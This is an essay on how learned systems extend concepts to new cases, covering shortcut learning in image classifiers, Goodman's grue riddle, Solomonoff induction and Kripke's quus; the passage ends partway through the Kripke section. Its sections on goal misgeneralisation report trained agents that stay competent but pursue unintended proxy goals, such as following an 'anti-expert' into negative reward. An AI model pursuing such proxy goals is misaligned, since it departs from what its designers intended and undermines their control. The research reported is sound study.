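# Which concepts a learned agent extends to new cases, and whether any fact settles it

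## What it means to extend a concept or a goal to new cases

A system that learns from a finite number of examples must then handle cases that were not among them. Extending a concept, or extrapolating it, means applying it to these new cases. A predicate is a word or formula that is true of some things and false of others, such as "green" or "is a coin", and a concept is whatever sorts things in this way in a mind or a machine. Agents extend goals too. An agent that has learned to fetch something in one kind of place will pursue something or other in the next.

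Any finite record of behaviour is consistent with many concepts and many goals that differ on cases outside the record. Philosophers call this underdetermination, and have studied it through invented predicates such as "grue", which applies to every emerald examined so far, just as "green" does. Engineers run into it when a program that passed its tests fails in use.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

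In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, on twenty photographs of wolves and huskies. They deliberately chose the photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On sixty further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

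The twenty labels fit at least four concepts:

| What the output "wolf" might track | The twenty training photographs | A wolf on grass | A husky on snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| a wolf | all correct | "wolf" | "husky" |
| snow | all correct | "husky" | "wolf" |
| a wolf on snow | all correct | "husky" | "husky" |
| a wolf, or snow, or both | all correct | "wolf" | "wolf" |

Two new photographs allow four pairs of answers, and for each pair, some concept gives those answers and fits all twenty labels. Likewise, *n* new photographs allow 2ⁿ sets of answers, and the labels alone rule out none of them, because a concept can always be defined by listing the photographs and their answers one by one.

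People who watch the classifier are in much the same position. Ribeiro and colleagues showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier labelled a husky on snow "wolf" and a wolf without snow "husky". Twelve students named snow as a possible cue, all alongside other guesses, and ten trusted the classifier. After the students saw which regions of the same photographs had most influenced each output, 25 named snow and three trusted the classifier. The experimenters acknowledge that the sample is small.

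### How training picks one concept

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train it by examples, a programmer runs the function on an example, measures how far the output is from the correct label (the loss), and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. After many repetitions, the function fits the examples. The wolf classifier was simpler. It took features from an early layer of a network that Google had already trained, and learned only how much weight to give each feature.

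In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe training as a search through a family of functions, one for each setting of the parameters, for a function that scores well on the training data. On their account, two settings may both score well on that data but give different outputs on other inputs. Training reaches one rather than the other partly by chance, such as through the parameters' random starting values, and partly because of inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learner prefer one of several hypotheses that fit its data equally well. In medical imaging, models with similar validation accuracy can differ substantially on unfamiliar data, and the random seed is one source of the variation, according to *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025).

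Inductive bias affects which rule a network learns when several fit its training data. In a toy task from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a fully connected network, whose units each take input from every pixel, to tell stars from moons. The stars always sat at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons in the other two corners. The network could have used shape, location or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It learned location, and its performance fell to chance when location no longer matched the class. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have learned that rule. Geirhos and colleagues trace inductive bias to the architecture, the training data, the loss function and the optimisation procedure.

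The usual check on a trained system would not have exposed the problem. Programmers set aside some examples from the training distribution, which is the range of situations the training examples come from and how often each occurs, and test the system on those. A network that goes by location passes this test but fails on images that are out of distribution, meaning that they are absent from the training distribution or very rare in it. A change from familiar situations to such ones is a distribution shift. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a case in which the usual check favored the worse classifier. Two classifiers sorted online posts into atheism and Christianity. One was trained on the raw posts, and the other on the posts after many of the words that would not carry over to other texts had been removed. On held-out posts, the first scored 94.0% and the second 88.6%. On web pages about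 the same subjects, the first scored 57.3% and the second 69.0%. The first had relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training posts, 99% of them about atheism.

Training by reward works on actions instead of labels. In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment, acts, and receives a numerical reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) write the reward as a function *R*: *S* × *A* × *S* → ℝ, which assigns a number to each combination of a state, an action and the state that follows. The agent chooses its actions by a rule called a policy, based on what it has observed. Training adjusts the policy so that actions that lead to high total reward become more likely. Langosco and colleagues stress that this does not guarantee that the agent pursues *R* itself. It may pursue a proxy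 goal, which is an unintended goal that leads to the same reward in training but differs from *R* elsewhere.

### Losing a skill and changing a goal

A distribution shift can make a trained agent fail in two ways, and Shah and colleagues produced both in a single agent. Its task was to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at the start. During training an expert bot visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow the bot. When the experimenters turned the agent's view upside down, its skills failed and it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always took a wrong order, the agent still avoided every obstacle, but it followed the anti-expert and collected one negative reward after another, even though it could observe the reward. Goal misgeneralisation is this second kind of failure, in which the agent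 stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the one its designers trained it for. It can do more harm than incompetence, since an agent that acted at random among the spheres would usually have scored 0 or 1, well above the one that followed the anti-expert.

"Visit the spheres in order" and "follow the partner" earned the same reward throughout training. In other cases, two goals earn similar but unequal rewards. In another of Shah and colleagues' environments, an agent gained a point for each apple, lost one whenever a monster caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. Its training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In test episodes of 200 steps, it kept gathering shields after the monsters were gone. It still collected apples, but it gathered more shields than an agent trained on long episodes. Training had never rewarded it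 for picking up a shield, which was evidence against valuing shields, but an agent that overvalued them did well enough in training that this evidence had little effect.

Shah and colleagues call an agent's behaviour consistent with a goal if one can view the behaviour as performing some task well, and the same behaviour can be consistent with several goals. The agent need not desire the goal or represent it internally. Langosco and colleagues, one of whose agents ran past the coin it had learned to reach, similarly use "behavioural objective" to mean the reward that an agent appears to optimise. They add that skills and goals are hard to separate in a classifier. The classifier in the wolf example can be described as a poor detector of wolves or a good detector of snow, and its outputs don't support one description over the other.

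### Three questions about one system

The predictive question is which concept the system will extend. The sixty further photographs let us answer it fairly well for the wolf classifier, which we can expect to say "wolf" where there is snow. Researchers can now make such predictions for much larger systems. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, test vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They erase an object from a photograph, leave its usual surroundings in place and ask whether the object is there. They then subtract the error rate for an unrelated absent object in the same picture, and the difference measures how much the model relies on the scenery. A similar test with misleading words pasted onto the image predicted which of nine further models real handwritten stickers would fool (rank correlation 0.93). In pre-registered tests, the method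 also helped to choose models for images with misleading scenery. It cut the chosen model's error from 30.4% to 18.8% on two image collections but, contrary to the prediction, brought no such gain on a third, COCO.

Model size is a much worse guide. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared 194 public models of up to 3.6 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. Larger models recognised ordinary images better (rank correlation 0.68). The paper also tested the models on pictures of cars pasted into town or country scenes, with a traffic light or a cow alongside. Accuracy on the hardest combinations had almost no correlation with model size (0.05) but did correlate with the amount of training data (0.41).

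The constitutive question is which concept the system has. Suppose the wolf classifier outputs "wolf" for a husky on white sand. It may have the concept of snow and have made a mistake, it may have the concept of a light lower edge and have made none, or it may have the concept of a wolf and apply it badly. A table of its outputs for every possible photograph would fully answer the predictive question but would be consistent with all three descriptions, because they differ only over which outputs are errors.

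Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, raises a related difficulty with thermometers calibrated by machine learning. Two of them may pass the same validation yet disagree by an amount that varies with the temperature, which makes it doubtful that either measures temperature reliably. Žliobaitė proposes a condition called measurement stability, which requires any two legitimate runs of the same learning process to give equivalent readings of the same observations in every context where the quantity itself is unchanged. The condition applies to a whole set of models, so inspecting a single thermometer can't show that it holds. Others doubt whether some systems have concepts of outside things at all. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask whether the internal states of a language model trained only on text are ever about dogs or rainstorms.

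Which concept the system ought to extend is the normative question. The obvious answer for the classifier is "wolf", since that was the label. But Ribeiro and colleagues wanted a bad classifier, to find out whether people would notice, and by that standard it did just what it should. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is ["in the eye of the beholder"](Geirhos and colleagues)

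Human judgement is not always the standard, since in medicine people may want a program that does better than they do. Someone could know what a wolf classifier will output for a cross between a wolf and a dog and still have no view about what it should output. Agreement that the classifier should pick out wolves also doesn't make it more likely to do so.

### Facts that might settle the matter

Nine kinds of fact are candidates for answering one or more of these questions.

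- Past behaviour is the record of outputs so far. On the twenty training photographs it fits every row of the table above.
- Dispositions are what a system would do in given circumstances, whether or not they ever arise, such as the output if someone painted out the snow. They go far beyond the record, but do not mark any output as a mistake.
- Counterfactual beliefs are what a system would believe or judge in circumstances that are not actual. A person who takes a husky for a wolf would withdraw the word on seeing its pedigree. The wolf classifier has no beliefs of this kind to consult.
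- Simplicity favours "wolf" over "wolf or snow", at least in English. It does not obviously favour "wolf" over "snow".
- Training history covers the examples, the procedure and the starting parameters. Anyone who knew how Ribeiro and colleagues chose their photographs could have guessed that the classifier would track snow.
- Internal representation is what the parts of a system respond to and pass on. *From What to How* (2025) reports on components inside CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and on more than 220 failures that they reveal, among them confusion over "crane" the bird and "crane" the machine. People still had to inspect the flagged components and put a concept to each.
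- The structure of the world may favour some concepts. Wolves share an ancestry and an anatomy, while the things that are wolves or snow share very little. Snow, though, is as real as wolves are.
- The designers' intentions may be what makes an output right or wrong, if the designers had only one intention and it covers the new case.
- A community's practice includes how zoologists, breeders and everyone else use the word "wolf" and correct one another's use of it.

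According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content*, specifying only the underlying facts leaves content completely indeterminate, because one could map those facts onto contents in any way. So someone who appeals to dispositions, for example, also needs a rule that leads from dispositions to one concept, and a reason to prefer that rule to its rivals.

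### Verdicts that depend on a language

A verdict is language-relative if it changes when someone describes the same facts with other basic predicates or variables. Simplicity is the easiest case. Suppose a photograph counts as "in keeping" if it shows a wolf with snow or a husky without. In a language whose basic words are "wolf" and "in keeping", speakers have to define "snow" as "wolf and in keeping, or husky and not in keeping". In a second language, the basic words are "snow" and "in keeping", and speakers have to define "wolf" as "snow and in keeping, or no snow and not in keeping". Each language can describe every photograph that the other can. But a learner that follows the instruction "choose the shortest concept that fits the twenty labels" will choose "wolf" in the first language and "snow" in the second.

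The same dependence affects tools for explaining classifiers. To explain a classifier's output on a photograph, Ribeiro and colleagues divide the photograph into patches, grey out some of them at random, record how the output changes, and fit a weighted sum that uses only a few patches. They choose the explanation *g* that minimises *L*(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*), where *L* measures how badly *g* imitates the classifier *f* on variants of the photograph, π gives more weight to variants close to the original, and Ω measures the complexity of *g* by the number of patches it uses. They acknowledge that the choice of units matters. If a classifier labels sepia photographs "retro", no selection of patches can explain why. The same classifier would have a short explanation if the units were colour tones.

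Some facts do not vary in this way, such as whether the program printed "wolf" for a certain photograph. A fact that is relative to a language can also still be useful if something other than the describer's taste supplies the language. In the stars-and-moons task, the fully connected network learned location because of how it was built, whichever words an observer might have used for the images. The learner's own features are therefore a reasonable language for measuring simplicity when the aim is prediction, but it is much less clear why they should also determine what counts as a wolf.

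## Green and grue emeralds: whether evidence favours one predicate

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the American philosopher Nelson Goodman asked when an observation supports a general claim. Finding a green emerald seems to support "all emeralds are green" and the prediction that the next emerald will be green. A predicate is projectible if its observed instances support predictions about unobserved ones. Goodman asked why "green" seems projectible and "grue" does not.

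### Goodman's riddle

The predicates "grue" and "bleen" depend on a chosen future date, such as 1 January 2030. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before that date, or if it is blue and no one does. A thing is bleen if it is blue and someone examines it before that date, or if it is green and no one does.

| | Someone examines it before 2030 | No one examines it before 2030 |
|---|---|---|
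| A green thing is | grue | bleen |
| A blue thing is | bleen | grue |

Suppose that all the emeralds people have examined so far are green. Since they were all examined before 2030, they are also all grue. Every emerald in the record is therefore an instance of both "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue". The first claim implies that emeralds first examined in 2030 or later will be green, and the second implies that they will be blue. If a general claim gains support from each of its instances, the record supports both predictions equally.

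All emeralds could be grue without any stone changing colour, because a blue emerald dug up in 2031 would have been blue all along. Waiting for the date to pass doesn't settle the question, since the date can always be set later. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, put it at 2020, and green emeralds found since then have refuted that version but fit the version for 2030.

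An obvious objection is that the definition of "grue" mentions a date and the definition of "green" does not. Goodman replied that this depends on which words a speaker starts with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", which would apply to things that are examined before 2030 and are grue, or are not examined before then and are bleen. Each pair of words can be defined from the other in the same way, so a rule against predicates that mention times would exclude "grue" in one language and "green" in the other.

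Briggs (2015), in *The Problem of Grue Isn't*, objects that the riddle rests on a confusion about causes. People expect green emeralds because they think that whatever makes emeralds green will keep doing so, and they know of nothing that would make later ones blue. This is a fair account of what people think, but the belief that the same cause is at work in unexamined stones is itself a projection from examined ones, and one can define a grue-like predicate for chemical composition as easily as for colour.

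The riddle differs from David Hume's older problem of what justifies any inference from past to future. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (Scorzato, 2025) describes Goodman as setting Hume's question aside and asking why people treat some conjectures as legitimate and reject others that the data support equally well. People will undoubtedly predict green, but even someone certain that the future will resemble the past needs to know in which respect, since blue emeralds in 2031 would resemble today's emeralds in being grue.

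### Habit, evolution and natural properties

Goodman's own answer was entrenchment. A predicate becomes entrenched as people make predictions with it, or with other words that are true of the same things. When two conflicting hypotheses both fit the evidence, Goodman rejected the one with the much less entrenched predicate. People have made many predictions with "green" and almost none with "grue".

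But a different history would have entrenched a different word. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, notes that Goodman could not show that the habit was more than a historical accident. One can also ask whether past speakers meant green by "green"; Saul Kripke uses "quus" to raise the same doubt about addition. Scorzato argues that entrenchment misdescribes scientific practice. Scientists choose a simple new theory over an old one patched with many exceptions, even though the old theory's vocabulary is more entrenched. It is also unclear how to count past uses, since someone can repeat a kitchen experiment thousands of times a day, while an experiment at CERN may take twenty years to prepare.

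W. V. Quine proposed in 1969 that our habit of grouping things by green rather than grue has a biological explanation. As Buckner recounts it, evolution shaped our senses to respond to properties that helped our ancestors survive, so green things strike us as alike and grue things do not. This explains people's behaviour well, but it is a much weaker reason to expect emeralds to be green in 2031, because all our ancestors lived before 2030. A creature that grouped things by grue would have found the same food and avoided the same predators. It would have needed a built-in clock, which may be why no such creature exists, but an animal's need for a clock has no bearing on the colour of emeralds. Quine expected sciences to gradually stop relying on our innate sense of similarity as they matured.

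David Lewis located the difference between green and grue in the properties themselves. In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), he held that a small number of properties, likely including mass and charge, are perfectly natural, and that things which share them are alike regardless of how anyone classifies them. Other properties are more or less natural depending on how long their definitions are in terms of the perfectly natural ones. "Green" would need a very long definition, but grue is less natural because its definition would have to include those of both green and blue, plus a date.

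If Lewis is right, there is a correct language in which to compare definitions, but it is still hard to know which one. All the evidence that mass is a natural property comes from before 2030, and it fits equally well with a property that matches mass until then and charge afterwards. Even if natural properties exist, emeralds may not share one. Scorzato makes a related objection to natural kinds in general. He argues that it is hard to say why "quark" is more natural than many grue-like concepts except by pointing out that our best theories use it, but naturalness was supposed to explain which theories to use.

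### Regions in a space of colours

Peter Gärdenfors represents concepts as regions in a space whose dimensions are qualities, such as hue and brightness. He proposes that natural properties correspond to convex regions. A region is convex if it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points.

On a graph with a stone's hue on one axis and the date of its first examination on the other, green is a band that runs across all dates. Grue is the green band up to 2030 and the blue band after that. A green stone first examined in 2020 and a blue stone first examined in 2032 are both grue. The point three quarters of the way along the line from the first to the second represents a stone first examined in 2029, with a hue three quarters of the way from green to blue. That stone is bleen, so grue is not convex.

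The result depends on the axes. If the vertical axis runs from grue to bleen instead of from green to blue, grue becomes an unbroken band and green jumps in 2030. Someone who uses convexity to favour green therefore needs a reason to prefer the hue axis. People judge similarity by hue and not by grue, which is a reason to use the hue axis when predicting how they will extend their colour words. It does not explain why emeralds should follow the axes of human perception.

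Scorzato finds convexity both too strong and too weak as a test of projectibility. It is too strong because physics relies on quantities, such as the wave function of a quark, that no one can measure directly and for which any choice of distance would be arbitrary. The test is also too weak, since someone can use only convex properties to state a crude general rule with a long list of exceptions, which would fit the data but be useless for predicting new cases.

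### Simplicity as length of description

Many people's first reaction to the riddle is that "all emeralds are green" is simpler. Computer science offers a way to measure this. A universal machine is a computer that can run any program, and the Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols *x* is the length of the shortest program *p* that makes such a machine *U* print it:

*K*(*x*) = min { ℓ(*p*) : *U*(*p*) = *x* }

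Here 0 stands for a green emerald and 1 for a blue one. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) illustrates the idea with two short Python programs. The one that prints zeros forever takes two lines, and the one that prints ten zeros and then ones forever takes six.

Ray Solomonoff turned this measure into a rule for prediction in 1964. The Solomonoff prior gives each string *x* the weight

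*M*(*x*) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*p*)),

where the sum covers every minimal program *p* whose output begins with *x*. It is roughly the chance that *x* would appear if coin flips supplied the program. Each additional bit of length halves a program's share, so short programs dominate the sum. To predict the next symbol, the learner compares the weights of the possible continuations of the string observed so far.

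Suppose that "all emeralds are green" takes 3 bits to state in a language with "green" and "blue" as basic words, and that "all emeralds are grue" takes 12. The prior odds are then 2⁻³ to 2⁻¹², or 512 to 1 in favour of green. By Bayes's rule, the learner multiplies these odds by the ratio of the evidence's probabilities under the two hypotheses. Under both, an emerald observed before 2030 is certain to be green, so after a thousand such emeralds the odds are still 512 to 1. If "grue" and "bleen" are the basic words instead, the lengths swap and the odds are 512 to 1 in favour of grue.

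| Basic words | Cost of "all green" | Cost of "all grue" | Odds, green to grue, before any evidence | After 1,000 green emeralds before 2030 | After one green emerald first examined in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| green, blue | 3 bits | 12 bits | 512 to 1 | 512 to 1 | grue refuted |
| grue, bleen | 12 bits | 3 bits | 1 to 512 | 1 to 512 | grue refuted |

Defenders of the Solomonoff prior answer with the invariance theorem. For any two universal languages *P* and *Q* there is a constant *c* such that, for every string *x*,

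|*K*ₚ(*x*) − *K*_Q(*x*)| ≤ *c*.

The proof uses an interpreter for *Q* written in *P*. Putting it in front of any *Q* program produces a *P* program that is longer by the size of the interpreter. The same works in the other direction. The size of each interpreter depends on the two languages and not on *x*, so the choice of language makes relatively little difference for long and complicated strings.

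For a choice between two short hypotheses, the constant can be decisive. In the example, one description length rises by 9 bits and the other falls by 9. This shifts the odds by a factor of 2¹⁸, or 262,144, from 512 to 1 in favour of one hypothesis to 512 to 1 in favour of the other. Interpreters for real programming languages are much longer than 9 bits. Muhlstein (2020) proves in *The Relativity of Induction* that the problem is general. A universal language is any computable pairing of descriptions with sequences, and one can rearrange finitely many of the pairs at will. So for any finite record and any finite set of hypotheses that fit it, each hypothesis is the shortest in some universal language.

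### What happens as data accumulate

The prior does come with a strong guarantee about the long run. Suppose that the true sequence is α and that the learner gives it prior weight *w*. Write ξ(αₜ | α₍<ₜ₎) for the probability that the learner gives to the correct symbol at step *t*, after seeing all the earlier ones. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) states the bound

Σₜ |1 − ξ(αₜ | α₍<ₜ₎)| ≤ ln(1/*w*).

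The learner's errors, added up over all time, never exceed a fixed number. If emeralds are always green, a learner whose language encodes that hypothesis in 3 bits has a total error of at most ln 8, about 2.1. If the encoding takes 12 bits, the limit is ln 4,096, about 8.3. So even a learner with a grue-like language cannot go on for ever confidently expecting blue emeralds next year. Neth also explains that any two Solomonoff priors come to agree as the data grow, except possibly in cases to which the priors give probability zero.

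None of this helps before 2030, because the bound limits the sum of the errors but not when they occur. A learner who speaks the grue language and considers only the two emerald hypotheses makes no errors up to that date, then gives a probability of 512/513 that the first emerald of 2030 will be blue. Seeing one green stone corrects the learner, but the riddle asks what to expect of that stone beforehand, when both learners have the same evidence. Neth therefore concludes that long-run agreement gives no reason to favour green over grue after finitely many emeralds. *Law without law* (2017) finds the same limitation using a yes-or-no test that gives the ordinary answer until an observer's record reaches length *N*, and the opposite answer afterwards. Its theorem that established regularities tend to persist applies to both the ordinary test and the reversing one, but only for sufficiently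 long records.

The gap would close if there were reason to treat one language as the right one. Hutter calls identifying "natural" universal machines the most important open problem in universal induction, and probably the hardest. One idea is to allow only machines that have a short interpreter on some reference machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that this only moves the choice to the reference machine. It also discusses an attempt to rank machines by the probability that one simulates another, which it calls remarkable but unsuccessful. Muhlstein argues from symmetry that no language is simplest in itself, because any language used as the standard makes the others look longer.

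### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems seem to show that no method of learning is better than any other. David Wolpert published a well-known version in 1996. Suppose a learner has seen some labelled cases and must predict whether the label of each unseen case is 0 or 1. Any such learner gets exactly half of these labels right on average, if all possible labellings of the unseen cases are given equal weight.

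For example, three unseen emeralds that are each green or blue have eight possible colour combinations. A learner that always predicts green is right about all three emeralds in one combination, two in three combinations, one in another three, and none in the last, for a total of 12 correct predictions out of 24. A learner that always predicts blue also gets 12 right, as does any other learner. As with the wolf photographs, the emeralds already observed rule out none of the combinations.

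The theorem implies that any learner that beats chance does so because its inductive bias matches the world. It does not imply that all learners do equally well in the actual world, where only one of the combinations occurs. Giving every combination equal weight is not a neutral starting point either, since it amounts to assuming that past cases carry no information about future ones. A learner who did this would give the next emerald a one-half chance of being green even after seeing a million green ones. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, takes the lesson to be that learning needs restrictive assumptions, which bring success in some circumstances and failure in others, but adds that exact results depend on what one counts as success, and that a universal method may exist if the standard is weak enough.

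No computer can calculate Solomonoff's prior, which is appealing because it assumes only that a computer could generate the data. Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument shows that no computable method can fully replace it. For any predictor that a computer can run, one can build a sequence by choosing, at each step, a colour to which the predictor gives a probability of one half or less. A computer can generate this sequence by running the predictor, yet the predictor never does better than guessing on it. If the predictor always gives each colour a probability of one half, an unbroken run of green emeralds is such a sequence.

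Neth argues that Solomonoff priors agree in the long run, but no one can use them because they cannot be computed. People can use computable approximations, but two of these may disagree forever, and more shared evidence may even drive them further apart. The choice between a "green" and a "grue" language may then permanently affect what they predict.

### A reply from learning theory

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues that vocabulary matters less than it seems to in the riddle. A speaker of the grue language can define "green" once and reuse the definition, which adds a fixed number of bits to a description. Even if the speaker spells out the definition every time, the description gets longer by at most a constant factor. Changing the basic words almost never affects how fast descriptions grow with the size of the learning problem,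 for example polynomially or exponentially.

How simple a theory looks can depend on what a language can express. To someone without differential equations, Newton's mechanics would be an enormous table of precalculated solutions, no tidier than Ptolemy's epicycles. Aaronson regards this gap in expressive power as objective, and grue as a "small-*n* effect" that fades as problems become larger.

A theorem about learning from examples gives the argument its force. Suppose that a learner considers a finite set *H* of hypotheses, including the true one, and draws *m* examples independently from a distribution *D*. A hypothesis that errs on more than a fraction ε of cases has a chance below (1 − ε)^*m* of fitting all the examples. The chance that any such hypothesis in *H* does so is therefore at most |*H*|(1 − ε)^*m*. To keep this below δ, it is enough that

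*m* ≥ (1/ε) ln(|*H*|/δ).

The number of examples a learner needs grows only with the logarithm of |*H*|, which is proportional to the number of bits needed to name a hypothesis. With ε and δ both at 0.01, a learner who considers all 4,096 hypotheses of 12 bits needs 1,293 examples. If a very awkward vocabulary added 9 bits to every description, the learner would have to consider 2²¹ hypotheses to cover the same ground and would need 1,917 examples, only 624 more.

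However, the theorem covers only new cases drawn from the same distribution *D* as the examples. Emeralds first examined in 2030 or later are not in the distribution of emeralds examined before then. "Green" and "grue" both have an error rate of zero on *D*, so the theorem holds whichever the learner picks. Aaronson considers this assumption the most serious drawback of the model and grants that the choice of basic words could matter for predicting the future colour of emeralds. He suspects that "grue" fits poorly with how the world is structured, and that no analysis of language will explain why. His argument shows that the choice of vocabulary makes little difference to a learner whose future cases are like its past ones, but the riddle concerns a learner whose future cases are not.

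### Restricting the language to what instruments measure

Scorzato's proposal combines Gärdenfors's convexity with description length. He begins with a more radical version of the grue trick, which collects all the laws of a theory into a single expression, Ξ, and states the theory as "Ξ = 0". Any theory then fits on one line, so simplicity is meaningless unless something rules out this formulation.

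His answer is that a theory includes a list of the quantities that it takes to be directly measurable, and that two formulations are equivalent only if they allow the same measurements with the same precision. The complexity of a theory *M* is the length of its assumptions *P* in the shortest equivalent formulation:

*C*(*M*) = min { length [*P*(*M*′)] : *M*′ equivalent to *M* }

He also requires that a single direct measurement give a central value with a convex margin of error. A thermometer may read 20 ± 1 °C, but it makes no sense for one reading to be "either 20 ± 1 °C or 30 ± 1 °C".

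Suppose a geologist measures the colour of a new emerald around midnight at the start of 2030, with a clock that may be a minute out. The colour reading has one compact margin of error. In the grue language, the result is "grue if before midnight, bleen if after", which splits the margin in two. By Scorzato's standard, the geologist has measured colour and time directly and grue only indirectly, so the grue theory has to include the definition of "grue" as an additional step.

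Scorzato argues that even an instrument built to measure grue directly would either have a wider margin of error or depend on some new observable quantity. That quantity could not replace colour, because other things stay green through 2030 and the grue theory must describe them too. The grue theory would thus be either less precise or longer. Also, after 2030 no one can tell whether a green emerald is grue or bleen without knowing when someone first examined it, and most collections don't record that.

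Today's instruments do break Goodman's symmetry. Green and grue can each be defined in terms of the other, but a colorimeter alone can detect green, while detecting grue also requires a clock. However, colorimeters, like emeralds, have been tested only before 2030, and the results fit the hypothesis that colorimeters respond to green light until then and to blue light afterwards. Someone who rejects that hypothesis because it conflicts with the physics of light is relying on laws whose evidence also dates from before 2030.

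Scorzato would not count this as a failure, since he thinks any demand for likely future success brings back Hume's problem. His rule describes which theories scientists accept, and is to be judged by how well it matches broad scientific consensus. He knows of no counterexample, although the case studies he cites in support are his own. If the rule holds up, it explains why scientists don't take "all emeralds are grue" seriously, but it gives no reason to think that the emeralds of 2031 will be green.

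### Predicates that image classifiers project

In their examples, the philosophers assume that people project the right predicates and that the strange ones are useless. Buckner questions this assumption with evidence from deep neural networks. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered or designed to make a network misclassify it. In the best-known case, adding a faint pattern, invisible to people, to a photograph of a panda led a network to label it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Researchers at first thought that such networks had learned random noise in their training images.

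Experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues in 2019, which Buckner discusses, made this hard to defend. Networks trained only on adversarial images classified new, unaltered photographs well. When the experimenters stripped the training images of features that people cannot recognise, the networks became harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photographs. Other groups replicated and extended the findings. So at least some of the features that make a network vulnerable carry real information about new photographs, and in Goodman's terms they are projectible.

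This is awkward for Quine's answer. Evolution may explain why people find some similarities obvious, but it does not show that other similarities are poor guides. Buckner's example is protein folding, where the program AlphaFold outperformed the best analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins. He speculates that it relied on patterns spread across the whole protein chain that people cannot grasp.

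But a feature can predict well without being a property of the thing it predicts. Buckner calls such features artifacts. On one of his cycling routes in Germany, sunlight flickering through the trees reliably set off a visual migraine, so the shimmering shape in his vision was a perfect sign that he was in that forest, though it was not part of the forest. He recommends looking for the same feature with many learning methods and checking whether intervening on it changes anything else. In his example, medication would have removed the shimmer without changing the trees. Finding a feature with several methods is good evidence that it is not an artifact only if the methods do not share the design choice that produces it, and researchers often do not know which choice that is.

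The experiments also leave open what happens beyond ordinary photographs. In ordinary photographs, the shape of a panda and the fine pattern that a network associates with pandas nearly always occur together, much as green and grue do before 2030. An engineer can separate the two by changing the pixels and see today which feature determines the network's label, whereas Goodman's emerald hunters cannot produce their disputed case before 2030. Whether that label is correct is a separate question. The altered photograph still shows a panda, because a panda stood in front of the camera. But many adversarial images are artificial from the start, and Buckner notes that there is usually no fact about what these really depict.

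## Plus and quus: whether use, dispositions or history fix a rule

Goodman assumed that "green" means green and asked what to expect of emeralds. Saul Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), asked what makes a word mean one thing rather than another. He drew his argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule, and presented it without endorsing it. His main example is the word "plus", but the argument applies equally to "green", to thoughts and to anything else with a meaning.

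### The sceptic's challenge

Suppose that Jones has never added a number as large as 57. Every speaker has some such limit, because nobody does more than finitely many sums, and 57 merely keeps the figures small. Jones now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that she has always used "plus" for a different function, quus:

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57

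*x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise

Every sum Jones has done so far fits both functions. If she meant quus, she should now answer 5 to go on using the word as she has.

Kripke grants that the suggestion is wild, but if it is false, some fact about Jones should make it false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that the sceptic allows Jones a perfect memory and access to every relevant fact about her mind and behaviour. So if she still can't find a fact that made it true that she meant plus, no such fact exists. The same reasoning applies to what she means now, and to every other word, so it seems that nobody means anything by anything. Kripke considers this conclusion incredible and self-defeating.

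To answer the sceptic, a fact must determine that Jones means plus rather than any quus-like rival. Many philosophers add that it must explain why she should answer 125, not just let us predict that she will. Others deny that meaning creates obligations, but the puzzle arises even without this second requirement.

Quus resembles grue, with numbers in place of dates, and both depend on the record of past cases being finite. A single green emerald first examined in 2030 would refute the claim that all emeralds are grue, but Jones's saying 125 would not refute Kripke's sceptic. The sceptic can agree beforehand that she will say it, because someone who meant quus might say 125 by mistake. The sceptic is asking what makes it true that Jones has one concept rather than the other, and would still ask this if everyone could predict her answers perfectly.

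### Instructions, feelings and simplicity

Jones might reply that she learned a general instruction rather than a list of sums. To add *x* and *y*, she counts out *x* marbles, counts out *y* more, then counts the whole heap. Kripke's sceptic answers that by "count" she may have meant "quount". Quounting a heap gives the same result as counting it, unless the heap was formed by joining two heaps and either had 57 or more marbles, in which case the result is 5. The instruction therefore doesn't settle which function she meant unless something settles what she meant by "count". A mental picture and any special feeling that comes with adding have the same weakness, because Jones could apply either to new cases in more than one way.

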